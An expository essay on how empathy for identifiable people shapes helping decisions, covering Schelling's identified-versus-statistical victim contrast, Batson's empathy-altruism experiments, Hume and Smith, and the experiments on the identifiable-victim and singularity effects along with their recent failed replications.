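# How empathy for identifiable people can distort decisions about whom to help

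## What empathy is, and what it means to call a motive biased

People often help because they feel for someone in particular, such as a neighbour or a child in a photograph. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long asked how well such feelings match the need that provokes them, and whether acting on them leads people to help the wrong people, or too few. Most modern research starts from a contrast that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The life you save may be your own* (1968).

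Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. People will swamp the post office with small coins to help her. But if they hear that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise slightly, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". Schelling expected the money to go to the girl even though the operation would extend her life by only a few months.

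The girl is an identified victim, a particular person who is already in need. The hospital patients are statistical victims: some people will die, and nobody can yet say which. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, reduce this difference to its minimum by counting a victim as identified once somebody has been chosen, even if the helper never learns anything about that person. They also quote Schelling, who guessed that the cause was emotional. A particular death, he thought, stirs up "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", and most of that vanishes when the death is a statistic.

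Schelling's larger purpose was to help governments weigh life-saving projects. As Banzhaf (2014) recounts in *Retrospectives*, he proposed that governments think about reductions in risk instead of individual lives. He hoped this would avoid the moral quarrel over what a life is worth, but the quarrel got worse.

### Four responses to a friend's loss

"Empathy" is used loosely for several states that often occur together. Take a woman whose brother has just died, and a friend who comes to sit with her. If the friend feels some of her grief, although he hardly knew the brother, that is affective empathy. If he works out that she is dreading the phone call to her parents, that is perspective-taking, which he could do without feeling anything himself. Compassion is his warm concern for her and his wish that things go better for her. Personal distress is his own discomfort at being in the room,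 which he can relieve by leaving.

The psychologist Daniel Batson doubts that people need to share another person's feelings in order to feel concern for them. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, he points out that people feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings to share. This seems a good reason for his doubt. Batson was replying to the primatologist Frans de Waal, who puts emotional resonance at the core of all empathic responses and treats concern for the other as a later layer.

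Batson also distinguishes two kinds of perspective-taking. The friend may imagine how the bereaved woman feels, or how he would feel if his own brother died. Imagining his own loss can give him clues to her feelings, but he may get so absorbed in it that he stops thinking about hers. Neither kind guarantees kindness, since a skilled chess player or negotiator works out what an opponent is thinking in order to win.

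The terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Batson calls compassion "empathic concern", and in his older papers simply "empathy". Some economists call the same thing "sympathy", but eighteenth-century philosophers usually used that word for something closer to affective empathy. A finding that "empathy" makes people help may therefore be about compassion only.

### Motive and judgement

Moral motivation is whatever moves a person to help. It differs from the judgement of whom it would be best to help, and a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. Loewenstein and Small's *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* illustrates the difference with two characters from *The Wizard of Oz*. Sympathy, their word for compassion, is the scarecrow, who has a heart but no brain. Deliberation is the tin man, who can calculate but does not care, and who on his own is "of no more use than a disconnected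 computer".

One of their examples is the rush to give blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The donors had good motives, but demand for blood had not risen, and blood banks had to destroy a large surplus. The opposite failure, which is less visible, happens when someone concludes that a dull, well-run charity deserves support but feels nothing and never sends the money.

Motive and judgement also affect each other. People who feel for a victim are good at finding reasons why that victim deserves help, so their reasoning is rarely as dispassionate as it looks. Judgement can also prompt feeling, as when someone unmoved by dysentery in Africa deliberately pictures their own child with the disease. The comparison to a disconnected computer is an exaggeration even on Loewenstein and Small's own account, since they accept that a person may judge a charity worthy of aid and give to it without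 feeling sympathy. Batson allows that people may also want to uphold a principle such as justice for its own sake, and a person with that motive could pay Schelling's hospital tax without feeling anything for the patients.

### Do people who feel compassion want to help, or to feel better?

Batson's best-known claim, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that compassion for a person in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define an ultimate goal as an end in itself rather than a step towards something else. On this definition, an altruistic helper need not make a sacrifice and may enjoy helping, provided the enjoyment is a by-product. A helper whose ultimate goal is their own welfare is an egoist, even if they do a lot of good.

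The main egoistic rival holds that people help to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer. Batson and Shaw quote the psychologist Martin Hoffman, who wrote that helping the victim is "usually the best way to get rid of the source" of that discomfort. Both accounts predict that compassionate people help more, so observing that they do cannot show which account is right.

Batson and his colleagues therefore varied how easily people could stop watching someone suffer. In a typical experiment, participants watched a "worker" who seemed to be reacting badly to a series of uncomfortable electric shocks, and then had the chance to take the remaining shocks themselves. The experimenters told some participants that if they declined they would have to keep watching, and told others that they would see no more. Leaving would end the observer's discomfort but do nothing for the worker. So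 if compassionate people help to relieve their own discomfort, they should help less when leaving is easy. If they want the worker's pain to stop, an easy exit should make little difference. For people who feel little compassion, both accounts predict less help when leaving is easy.

By 1991 the group had run more than half a dozen experiments of this design. Batson and Shaw report that an easy exit reduced helping only among participants who felt more personal distress than compassion. Highly compassionate participants still volunteered for the shocks. Further experiments tested other egoistic explanations, such as the wish to avoid guilt. In one, participants learned that most of the people asked before them had refused, but the compassionate ones did not use this as an excuse to refuse too.

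Even the critics found this impressive. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues concede that independent researchers had generally supported the hypothesis too. But they object that Batson ruled out selfish motives one at a time, in different situations, so guilt might have been at work in the experiment that ruled out sadness, and sadness in the one that ruled out guilt. They also propose a new rival explanation, "oneness", the sense that part of oneself is in the other person. In their first study, 90 students imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a relative had just lost their apartment, and chose among seven levels of help, the lowest being none. Across three studies, compassion no longer predicted willingness to help once the analysis accounted for oneness.

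This is a weaker case for egoism than it sounds. The students in that first study only said what they would do, without giving anything up. And if a woman takes in her evicted sister because she sees something of herself in her, calling that selfish stretches the word's usual meaning a long way.

For the question of bias, the dispute between the two accounts matters less than their agreement that empathy gives no motive to help the patients in Massachusetts. On Batson's account, the motive can be entirely unselfish and still be lopsided, because it aims only at the welfare of the person for whom one feels compassion. On the distress account, it aims at relieving a discomfort that statistical victims never caused.

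### What Hume and Smith had already seen

David Hume had noticed this lopsidedness more than two centuries earlier. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he says feelings pass between people much as motion passes between strings wound to the same pitch. But he says we sympathise more with people near us than with people far away, with acquaintances more than strangers, and with countrymen more than foreigners. He also thought that the particular affects the imagination more than the general does, and that our sentiments are hard to stir when their objects are "loose and undetermin'd". To illustrate this, he contrasted relieving one poor person, which benefits somebody definite, with upholding a system of justice, which benefits society at large, much like Schelling's contrast between the girl and the tax.

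Hume held that moral approval comes from sympathy, and he raised an objection to this view himself. We sympathize more with people who are near or familiar to us, so if approval comes from sympathy, it should vary in the same way, yet we think a virtue as good in China as in England. He answered that people correct for their position by judging from "steady and general points of view", just as nobody calls a face less beautiful because it is twenty paces away. A diligent servant may inspire warmer feelings than the Roman patriot Marcus Brutus, but we do not rank the servant's character higher.

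Hume was explaining how people judge character, which is easier to do impartially than sending money. He also thought that the correction sometimes changes only what we say, and that in general "our passions do not readily follow the determination of our judgment".

Adam Smith's famous example of the problem, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, is an earthquake that swallows the whole empire of China. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow, reflect on the precariousness of life, perhaps speculate about the effect on trade, and then go about his day. But if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he would not sleep that night. Smith then asks whether this man would sacrifice a hundred million strangers to save the finger, and answers that human nature "startles with horror" at the thought. Smith argues that conscience stops him, rather than benevolence, which Smith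 calls a "feeble spark". The man looks at himself as an impartial spectator would and sees that he is one of a multitude.

The earthquake story weighs oneself against others, whereas both sides in Schelling's case are strangers. Smith also wasn't troubled that we feel little for distant people. He thought that if we can neither serve nor hurt them, anxiety on their behalf only makes us miserable and does them no good. Europeans in 1759 were in roughly that position towards China, but anyone with a bank account today can much more easily help people far away.

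In the twentieth century, the psychologist Martin Hoffman named two limits of empathy. Familiarity bias is the tendency to empathise more with family, friends, members of one's own group and people like oneself. Here-and-now bias is the tendency to empathise more with someone suffering in front of us than with someone who is absent or will suffer in the future.

Similarity to oneself does not fully explain empathy, though. Batson and his colleagues had undergraduate women read about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Kayla was described as a fellow student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women felt least concern for the student, who was most like them. On a scale from 1 to 7, their concern averaged 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson takes this as a sign that compassion for strangers grows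 out of parental care.

### Biased compared with what?

A bathroom scale is biased if its readings depart from the true weight, but compassion has no equivalent true value. Anyone who calls compassion biased therefore needs to say what standard they are judging it by, and writers on this subject use at least three.

The least demanding standard is consistency, by which a person is biased if they value like cases differently. For example, *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) says it probably makes no sense to treat a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population differently from one to which everybody is susceptible and which kills a tenth. The number of deaths is the same, and only the description differs. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that the preference for identified victims is a bias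 only in this sense. Since there is no correct amount to give to someone in need, nobody can say that people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones, only that they "care inconsistently". By this standard, a donor could remove the bias by giving identified victims less, and someone who never gave anything to anybody would be perfectly consistent.

Experiments can detect inconsistency by describing the same need differently to different groups and comparing their responses. Psychologists often report the difference as d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. When other researchers repeat a study with many more participants and a plan of analysis fixed in advance, their estimate usually deserves more weight than the original,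 because small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking. For example, a large later replication of the work of Small and colleagues, with hypothetical donations, found no preference for the identified child. Small and colleagues' point about the meaning of "bias" does not depend on that result.

Arguments over bias are often entirely about whether two cases are really alike. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the economist Robert Frank reports that Schelling did not think it economically irrational for a town to spend millions on rescuing a trapped miner and then refuse to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save one life a year on average. Schelling held that the town is buying different things, because abandoning a known person in distress is not the same as leaving a small risk in place.

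In a stricter sense, a preference is biased if it departs from the person's own considered judgement, the view they hold after thinking it over. Jenni and Loewenstein built that test into their first study by having some participants rate the importance of each case by itself and others compare the cases directly. By this standard, a donor who gives to the girl is biased if, on seeing the hospital figures beside her photograph, they wish they had given to the hospital, but not if they still prefer the girl. But a person's considered judgement may be worse than their feeling. Loewenstein and Small recall the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's example of Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, and out of sympathy does not.

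The most demanding standard is impartiality, which counts equal needs equally, whoever has them. By that standard, Loewenstein and Small write, victims who are near us, like us or vividly presented to us are "no more deserving of aid" than others. They suspect that few people would accept equal weights for everyone even after deliberation, so a person can follow their own considered judgement and still not be impartial. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault. Jenni and Loewenstein cite Douglas MacLean, who holds that heroic rescues defy economic sense compared with what society spends on reducing statistical risks, and Allan Gibbard, who holds that it is immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved. Jenni and Loewenstein suggest that the answer depends partly on why people prefer the identified victim. If people prefer a victim because television has made her familiar,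 a government that ranked victims the same way would be letting media coverage decide who gets help.

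## Identified and statistical victims

In 1987 an eighteen-month-old girl, Jessica McClure, spent 58 hours at the bottom of a well in Texas while the news media followed the rescue. She is the standard example of an identified victim, but she differed in several ways from the children who would die of preventable illness that year. The accident had already happened to one particular child, and the public knew her name and face. She was certain to die without a rescue, whereas any one child in the population has only a small risk of dying of a given disease. She was also the only child in the well, so saving her meant saving everyone at risk there.

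Research on the identifiable-victim effect (the tendency to help identified victims more than statistical ones) is hard to interpret because researchers have used "identifiable" to mean several different things. An experimenter can settle who the victim is without giving a name, or add a photograph without changing the odds of death, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

### Which difference matters?

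Jenni and Loewenstein tried to separate these differences by writing pairs of short scenarios meant to differ in only one respect. The 127 participants, mostly students and shoppers, gave no money; 86 rated the scenarios one at a time and 41 compared each pair directly.

One pair of cases varied how much people knew about the victim. After a road accident, either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents needed a helicopter rescue. Most raters scored the two cases equally, and the rest leaned slightly towards the anonymous victim, by 13 to 8. Another pair varied certainty. In one version, a contaminated yogurt would definitely kill ten of its thousand buyers. In the other, each buyer had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal allergy, so ten deaths was only the best estimate. Raters favoured preventing the certain deaths by 26 to 6, but people who saw both versions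 together split 11 to 8, so people may drop this preference once they notice it.

The proportion of people at risk who could be saved made a bigger difference. In one version, 25 people die every year at a particular highway interchange, and a new programme would save all of them. In the other, 50,000 people die every year on American roads, and a programme would save exactly 25. Raters favoured the interchange programme by 44 to 13, and people who compared the two directly favoured it by 21 to 3. Psychologists call this the proportion effect, in which concern depends on the fraction of some reference group that can be saved as well as on the number. A single identified victim is the extreme case, because saving that person saves the whole group.

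A second study, which gave new scenarios to 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, produced much the same pattern. People gave higher priority to saving two pedestrians a year when those were two of the four killed at an intersection than when they were two of the 1,700 killed in the whole state, although the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .06). Describing a man or woman trapped by an earthquake made no reliable difference. People who also saw a photograph said they cared slightly less, but that difference could have been chance. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable-victim effect might be just the proportion effect.

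That conclusion seems too strong. As they point out, a programme that ends all deaths at one interchange may look more believable or better value than one that saves 25 people out of 50,000, and a person could prefer it for those reasons. Their study also never compared a victim who had already been singled out with one who had not. They varied whether the harm had already happened, using a story about someone whom a pesticide had poisoned or was about to poison, and raters preferred prevention by 24 to 12. But in both versions one particular person was in danger.

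### A victim already chosen

Small and Loewenstein kept the size of the reference group the same and changed only whether the person to be helped had already been chosen.

Their first experiment adapted the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another player who has no say. Students sat in cubicles in groups of ten, each with $10 in tokens. Half of them, the "victims", drew cards that required them to return their tokens. Each student who had kept the money then chose how much of it to give to a victim, whom they would know only by a number. In some sessions, the givers drew the victim's number from a bag before deciding. In others, they decided first, knowing that they would draw a number immediately afterwards.

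Participants who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, against $2.12 for those who had not (d of about 0.6). About 46 per cent of those who had drawn gave half the money or more, compared with 19 per cent of those who had not. The share who gave nothing was similar (15 and 19 per cent), so drawing the number beforehand increased how much people gave but had little effect on whether they gave.

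Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions to one version or the other, but they analysed the 76 allocations as though they had assigned each student separately. If something in one session affected everybody in the room, their test would overstate the evidence. This is probably a minor worry because the students couldn't talk to or see each other, but the p-value was .02, not far below the usual .05 threshold.

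The second experiment used a real charity. The researchers paid 234 people in airports, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh $5 for an unrelated survey, and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes with and for poor families. The letter briefly described four real families on the waiting list. One was headed by a single mother of four whose house had a leaky roof and birds in the attic. Half the people read that Habitat had already decided which family would get the next house, and half read that it would decide later. Neither group learned which family would get the house.

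People gave an average of $2.93 of their $5 if Habitat had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had not. This time, part of the difference was in how many people gave anything, which was 69.5 per cent in the first case and 56.9 per cent in the second. The effect size (d) was about 0.26, less than half that of the laboratory result (p = .05).

Small and Loewenstein checked whether the wording had changed what people believed about the charity. They gave the letters to 42 other students, who thought the money equally likely to reach a family, and the family equally needy, whichever version they read. The versions also didn't differ in how sympathetic or responsible the students felt, or in whether they had imagined being in the family's situation. With only 21 people reading each letter, the survey could have missed a fairly large difference, and the students were not deciding about real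 money. Small and Loewenstein favoured an emotional explanation, but they accepted that their own data did not support it.

### Rokia

The best-known experiment, the first study by Small and colleagues, compared two appeals that differed by far more than one word. People on a university campus in Pennsylvania earned $5 for a survey and could then give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that she was desperately poor and faced severe hunger. Others read statistics about food shortages: more than three million children affected in Malawi, three million hungry people in Zambia, and eleven million people in Ethiopia who needed immediate food aid.

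Half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson about the identifiable-victim effect, and a later discussion of how to correct for the effect covers their results. The other half gave an average of $2.83 if they read about Rokia and $1.17 if they read the statistics. Small and colleagues don't report the spread for each group, but d must have been around 0.9, conventionally a large effect. The gap was similar in their third study, $2.38 against $1.14.

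The donations were real and the result appeared twice, but it doesn't show why people gave more to Rokia. She had a name and a face, and she was also one child, while the statistics concerned millions, so the proportion effect could have contributed. The letters also promised different things. Donors read that any money they gave would go to Rokia and improve her life, and that the charity would help to feed and educate her, whereas the statistical letter listed disasters. Somebody who felt equally sorry for Rokia and a hungry Zambian could still have thought that their $3 would do more good for Rokia.

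The participants' reported feelings don't settle the question either. After choosing their donation, they answered five questions, including how upsetting the situation was and how touched they felt. Small and colleagues combined the answers into one scale and found no significant difference between people who had read about Rokia and people who had read the statistics (p = .18). The correlation between feelings and giving was highest among those who read about Rokia without the lesson, at .55, against .39 for those who read the statistics without the lesson. Small and colleagues called this suggestive, which overstates it, because with about thirty people per group a gap that size could easily arise by chance. In addition, two of the five questions were about moral responsibility and whether giving was appropriate, and people who have just given away $3 have a reason to rate both highly.

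### What larger samples found

In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons of appeals with and without identified victims. The average effect was r = .05, according to the psychologist Gilad Feldman's signed peer review of another team's study plan. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with another. Whether a donor saw an identified victim would therefore account for 0.25% of the variation in giving. Expressed as d, the effect is about 0.1.

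To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small (d = 0.1), an experimenter needs nearly 1,600 people in each group, and Small and colleagues had about thirty. With thirty people per group, a difference is significant only if the observed d is above about 0.5, so a study of that size will either find no significant difference or overstate the effect at least fivefold. Since striking results are also more likely to be published, the average effect in published studies is likely to be too high.

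Lee and Feeley checked for publication bias by plotting each study's result against its precision, and saw no serious problem. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024), Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several statistical models, some of which allow for publication bias. They found moderate evidence of bias, and after they corrected for it the average effect fell to r = .002, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to .004. In their analysis, the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

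Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about how bias works, and nobody knows how many studies went unpublished. But there is reason for suspicion even without the correction, because Feldman notes that the three studies with the greatest statistical power all found effects close to zero, including one with 12,802 participants that found r = .004. Feldman has a stake in this, since he ran several of the failed replications. He discloses this in his review and says he came to the subject hoping to find a solid phenomenon.

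A pooled average near zero is compatible with a real effect in some settings and the opposite effect in others, and the studies Lee and Feeley pooled did vary more than chance would explain. But even in the most favourable groups, such as studies from the United States, the uncorrected averages were only about .10 to .13. More importantly, Lee and Feeley required every identified victim to come with personal information such as a name, age, picture or story, and they left out Small and Loewenstein's two experiments and Jenni and Loewenstein's. Their average, corrected or not, is therefore evidence about the effect of personal information. It has little bearing on the proportion effect or on whether it matters that a victim has already been chosen.

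Maier, Wong and Feldman also ran the large replication of the Rokia experiment mentioned earlier. FORRT, an organisation that keeps a public atlas of replications, lists only this attempt to replicate Small and colleagues and records it as failed. The type of appeal explained none of the variation in giving (a partial eta squared of .000, with an interval up to .003). In the original first study the same statistic, which measures the share of variation explained once other factors in the experiment are set aside, was .06. The replication therefore rules out an effect anywhere near the original size, but not quite Lee and Feeley's uncorrected average of a quarter of one per cent (.0025), which is just inside the interval.

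FORRT's entry on *The "identified victim" effect*, a 2005 paper by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, records another team's failed replication in 2024, in which people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. This tests the effect of names and pictures more cleanly than the Rokia study did, because there was one victim in each case. Feldman's review also mentions three studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 people from several countries, in which identification made no overall difference to anything they measured.

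In June 2026, though, the review article *Psychological Mechanisms and Impacts of the Identifiable Victim Effect* still described the contrast between reactions to individuals and to anonymous groups as "a major paradox in behavioral science". The failed replications are not yet widely known, even among people who write about the effect.

### More distress, no more money

The most informative recent failures measured feelings as well as donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports a series of online experiments in which American participants said how much they would give but didn't pay.

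In the first experiment, people imagined that a kindergarten was asking for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Some also saw a photograph of one of the children, a small girl. Those who saw her offered $64.20 on average and those who didn't offered $72.64, a difference well within what chance could produce. The second experiment, with 1,194 participants, added a stronger version in which people learned that the girl was called Laura, was four years old, and liked kindergarten because she could play with toys she didn't have at home. The average offer was $97.52 with Laura's story, $65.43 with only the photograph, and $78.97 with neither. People offered the most with Laura's story, as the effect predicts, but the differences were not significant (p = .086).

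A separate group of 596 people read the same appeals and rated their feelings. Those who read Laura's story reported more personal distress, measured by questions about feeling sad, downhearted or uneasy. Their distress averaged 3.53 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.79 among those who read about the children in general. Their sympathy ratings were only slightly higher, at 4.26 compared with 4.02, and that difference could have been due to chance.

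Moche and colleagues then tried to produce the effect in a third experiment, in which 1,500 people read about the kindergarten. The researchers also asked those who saw the girl to vividly imagine a child who gets no present on Christmas Day, including where the child is, what she looks like and what one can hear. This increased distress, sympathy and compassion, but it did not significantly increase donations (p = .618).

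The fourth experiment used material that had produced the effect in earlier research. Some people read about a hospital that treats childhood cancer, and others read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of it, with her name, age and picture. Both groups learned that the hospital was treating 20 uninsured children and needed money. The letter caused more distress, but the people who read it offered less, $55.51 against $70.70, a statistically significant difference.

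The study materials may partly explain this reversal. The girl in the letter was already dead, so no donation could help her, whereas people who read about the hospital learned more about the work their money would pay for. In the kindergarten studies, the money always went to all twenty children, but the photograph showed only one of them. In the Rokia experiment, by contrast, donors were offering to help the child in the picture. Moche and colleagues have shown that adding a face to an appeal for a group can leave donations unchanged, but their studies provide less evidence about appeals to help the person pictured.

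### Possible excuses for the failures

Defenders of the effect have several explanations for results like these, and some are better than others.

One possible explanation for the weaker effect in later studies is that they used imaginary money. Moche and colleagues call this an important limitation of their work, and Small and Loewenstein had already suggested that people feel less when they only think about giving. Lee and Feeley's figures offer weak support for this explanation. In studies that measured real gifts, the average effect was r = .08, which is still less than one per cent of the variation, before any correction for bias. Imaginary money also can't explain the result of a field experiment that Lesner and Rasmussen published in 2014, in which a charity posted real appeals to more than 25,000 past donors. The letter about one identified victim did not bring in significantly larger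 donations than the letter about statistical victims. Past donors may have needed less persuading than strangers on a campus, but charities send them a great many appeals.

A ceiling on the scale could also hide an effect, because there is no room for a difference if most people in both groups give the maximum. The original studies capped donations at $5, and in the Habitat experiment nearly half of the people who read that a family had been chosen gave the full amount, yet the effect still appeared. Moche and colleagues let people name any sum, so no ceiling could have hidden a difference in donations. But a few people offered enormous amounts, which made the results so noisy that in the first experiment a photograph could have raised offers by about $13 without being detected. Ceilings might matter more for feelings, since even people who saw no photograph rated their compassion at about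 5.5 out of 7, leaving little room for Laura's photograph to increase it.

The first kindergarten experiment may have described its victims too thinly, since it added only a photograph. That objection doesn't fit the experiments with Laura's story, the Christmas-morning exercise or the parents' letter, all of which made people more distressed. If a description counted as strong enough only when it made people give more, no failed experiment could be evidence against the effect.

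The results may also depend on who takes part. The early studies mostly recruited passers-by who had just received five one-dollar bills, while the later ones recruited people who take part in studies on websites to earn money. Several researchers have proposed that the effect exists for some people or in some states of mind. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, Sabato and Kogut (2021) put people in good or bad moods and found that those in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while those in a good mood did not. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart and colleagues (2018) failed to find that people gave more to one victim than to many, but suggested that less analytical people may respond more to an individual. *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* (2025) argues that a concrete description of a cause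 raises giving among people who value loyalty highly and lowers it among people who don't.

If the last of these is right, a mixed sample would be expected to show an average near zero, and a charity could lose money by featuring an identifiable person in its appeal, depending on its donors. But the first study behind that claim had 299 participants, and showing that an effect differs between two kinds of people usually takes many more participants than showing the effect itself. The field has already had one round of striking results from small samples. Until somebody repeats the mood and loyalty findings with thousands of people, it seems reasonable to treat them as guesses about where an effect might still be found.

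### Does feeling drive the effect?

Most psychologists follow Schelling in attributing the effect to emotion. Dickert and colleagues (2016) give the usual explanation in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, which is that a concrete person is easier to picture than an anonymous one, and the mental image evokes stronger emotions, which lead to larger donations. The paper adds that the same mechanism can reduce help, because people who blame a victim may feel more strongly against an identified one.

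There is fairly good evidence that identifiable victims evoke stronger feelings, at least of distress. Moche and colleagues found this repeatedly, and they describe the identifiable-victim effect as robust for feelings but not for donations. The link from feeling to giving looks weak. People in the original Rokia study gave more without reporting significantly stronger feelings, while the later experiments increased reported feelings but not donations. Sabato and Kogut's results do fit the usual account, because emotional reactions in their studies followed the same pattern as donations.

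A rough calculation suggests how these findings could all be true. In the kindergarten study, Laura's story raised one measure of distress by about a third of a standard deviation. Among people who had read her story, the correlation between that measure and the amount they offered was between .26 and .30. Even if that correlation exists entirely because distress makes people give, the story should raise donations by only about a tenth of a standard deviation (a third of .28). That is the size of Lee and Feeley's uncorrected average, and far too small for any of these experiments to detect reliably. So identification may well increase feeling, and feeling may well drive some giving, while the combined effect on donations is close to zero.

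The kind of feeling may matter too. In Batson's experiments with electric shocks, people who felt mainly personal distress helped less when they could easily leave. Distress may therefore do little to increase helping in an online survey, where participants can leave by clicking to the next page. Batson would predict that compassion increases helping, but identification raised compassion much less consistently than it raised distress. This account fits most of the results, but not the Christmas-morning experiment, where compassion rose and donations did not change. The rise in compassion, from 5.23 to about 5.5 on a seven-point scale, may have been too small to affect donations.

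Some explanations of the original findings don't depend on stronger feelings. The simplest is that small samples and selective publication exaggerated the effect. Small and Loewenstein offer another, based on reasons for acting, for the experiments in which nobody knew anything about the victim. They describe a study in which people imagined taking a bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, then decided whether to bet again. Most wanted to bet again if they had won, and most did if they had lost, but most declined if they didn't yet know the result. Knowing the outcome seems to give people a reason to act that they don't come up with beforehand, even when the outcome makes no difference to their choice. Likewise, a donor who reads that Habitat has chosen a family may find it easier to think "this family needs a house" than to work out that some family will need one whichever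 is chosen.

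## One victim and many

People may have given more to Rokia partly because she was only one child. Psychologists use three overlapping terms for how the number of victims can affect people's concern and willingness to help. Scope insensitivity means that concern or giving barely rises with the number affected. The singularity effect is the tendency to help one identified person more than a group with the same need. Compassion fade means that concern or giving falls as the number rises.

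Suppose that separate sets of people read an appeal for 1, 8 or 1,000 named children, and that the average gift for one child is $5. These invented figures show what each term would mean:

| | 1 child | 8 children | 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope insensitivity | $5.00 | $5.20 | $5.50 |
| Singularity effect | $5.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Compassion fade | $5.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

The singularity effect concerns only the difference between one victim and several, so it does not imply that a thousand children would get less than eight. Donors who show compassion fade across the whole range, as in the bottom row, also show the singularity effect. Researchers often blur the terms. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) note that "the collapse of compassion" has meant a decline in some papers and only the absence of a rise in others.

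Someone who gives $5 whether eight children are hungry or a thousand may be making no mistake, because $5 buys the same amount of food either way. But if the same total sum would save either one child or eight, money given towards the eight does eight times as much good. A donor who gives the same amount in both cases is acting as if saving the other seven children made no difference.

### A square root of concern

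Surveys about public goods provide some of the plainest examples of scope insensitivity. *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) describes a 1993 survey that asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers varied only slightly whether the nets would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. In another study, people would not pay significantly more to save ten times as many human lives.

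The psychologist Paul Slovic attributes such results to psychic numbing, in which each further life at risk adds less feeling than the one before. In a simple model, concern grows as a power of the number of people affected. If the exponent is 0.5, concern is the square root of that number, so a hundred deaths feel only ten times as bad as one, or a tenth as bad per person.

On this curve, saving one person feels less worthwhile when more people are at risk. Saving the only person at risk lowers concern by one unit. If 88 people are at risk, saving one of them lowers concern from 9.38 to 9.33, about a twentieth of a unit, although the person saved gains just as much.

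The exponent is only an illustration. It predicts that people would pay ten times as much for a hundred times as many birds, so a curve that fitted the survey would have to be much flatter. More importantly, a curve with any exponent above zero keeps rising, so eight victims always evoke more concern than one. This means diminishing sensitivity can explain scope insensitivity but not compassion fade or the singularity effect. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) therefore propose a curve that flattens and eventually falls.

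### One sick child or eight

The best-known evidence that one victim can attract more help than a group comes from experiments by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In *The "identified victim" effect*, they told students about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive new drug to survive. The sum needed was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases, and the drug would go to all the children or none. Some students learned nothing more, while others also saw the children's ages, names and photographs.

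In the second experiment, 112 students, about 28 for each version, said how much they would give. Offers averaged 52.9 shekels for one identified child and 29.9 for eight identified children. Without the identifying details, they averaged 36.1 for one child and 45.4 for eight. A name and photograph raised offers for a single child but not for a group. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of identifying the children depended on how many there were. The interaction was significant (p < .009), although offers varied so widely that in three of the four versions the standard deviation exceeded the average.

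Students also reported more distress over the single identified child (5.3 on a seven-point scale) than over the unidentified child (3.96) or either group (4.4). Their compassion hardly differed between versions. Kogut and Ritov concluded that distress accounted for at least part of the effect.

The effect also appeared with real money. In a third experiment, 78 students who had just earned 10 shekels gave an average of 6.37 to one identified child and 3.22 to eight (d of about 0.7). In Kogut and Ritov's companion paper, 153 students deciding what to do with 20 shekels gave 10.71 to the single identified child and 5.03 to the identified group. A belief that eight families could more easily raise the money themselves does not seem to explain the gap, because another 166 students judged the chances of reaching the target to be about the same in every version. When the sum needed was eight times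 higher for eight children, so that the cost per child was equal, students still offered more for one child (38.62 shekels) than for eight (27.85).

These results are more consistent than the Rokia study's, but they all came from one pair of researchers, who studied students at one university and used the same photographs. Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated the 112-student experiment with Americans recruited online and analysed 1,835 responses, about sixteen times the original number. FORRT records this as a failed replication. Some participants read about children described as American or Russian, which is relevant to favouritism towards one's own group.

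In the four versions that matched the original experiment, Majumder and colleagues found that neither the number of children, nor identification, nor the interaction between them made a reliable difference to donations, distress or compassion. The interaction had a partial eta squared of .062 in the original and .00 in the replication.

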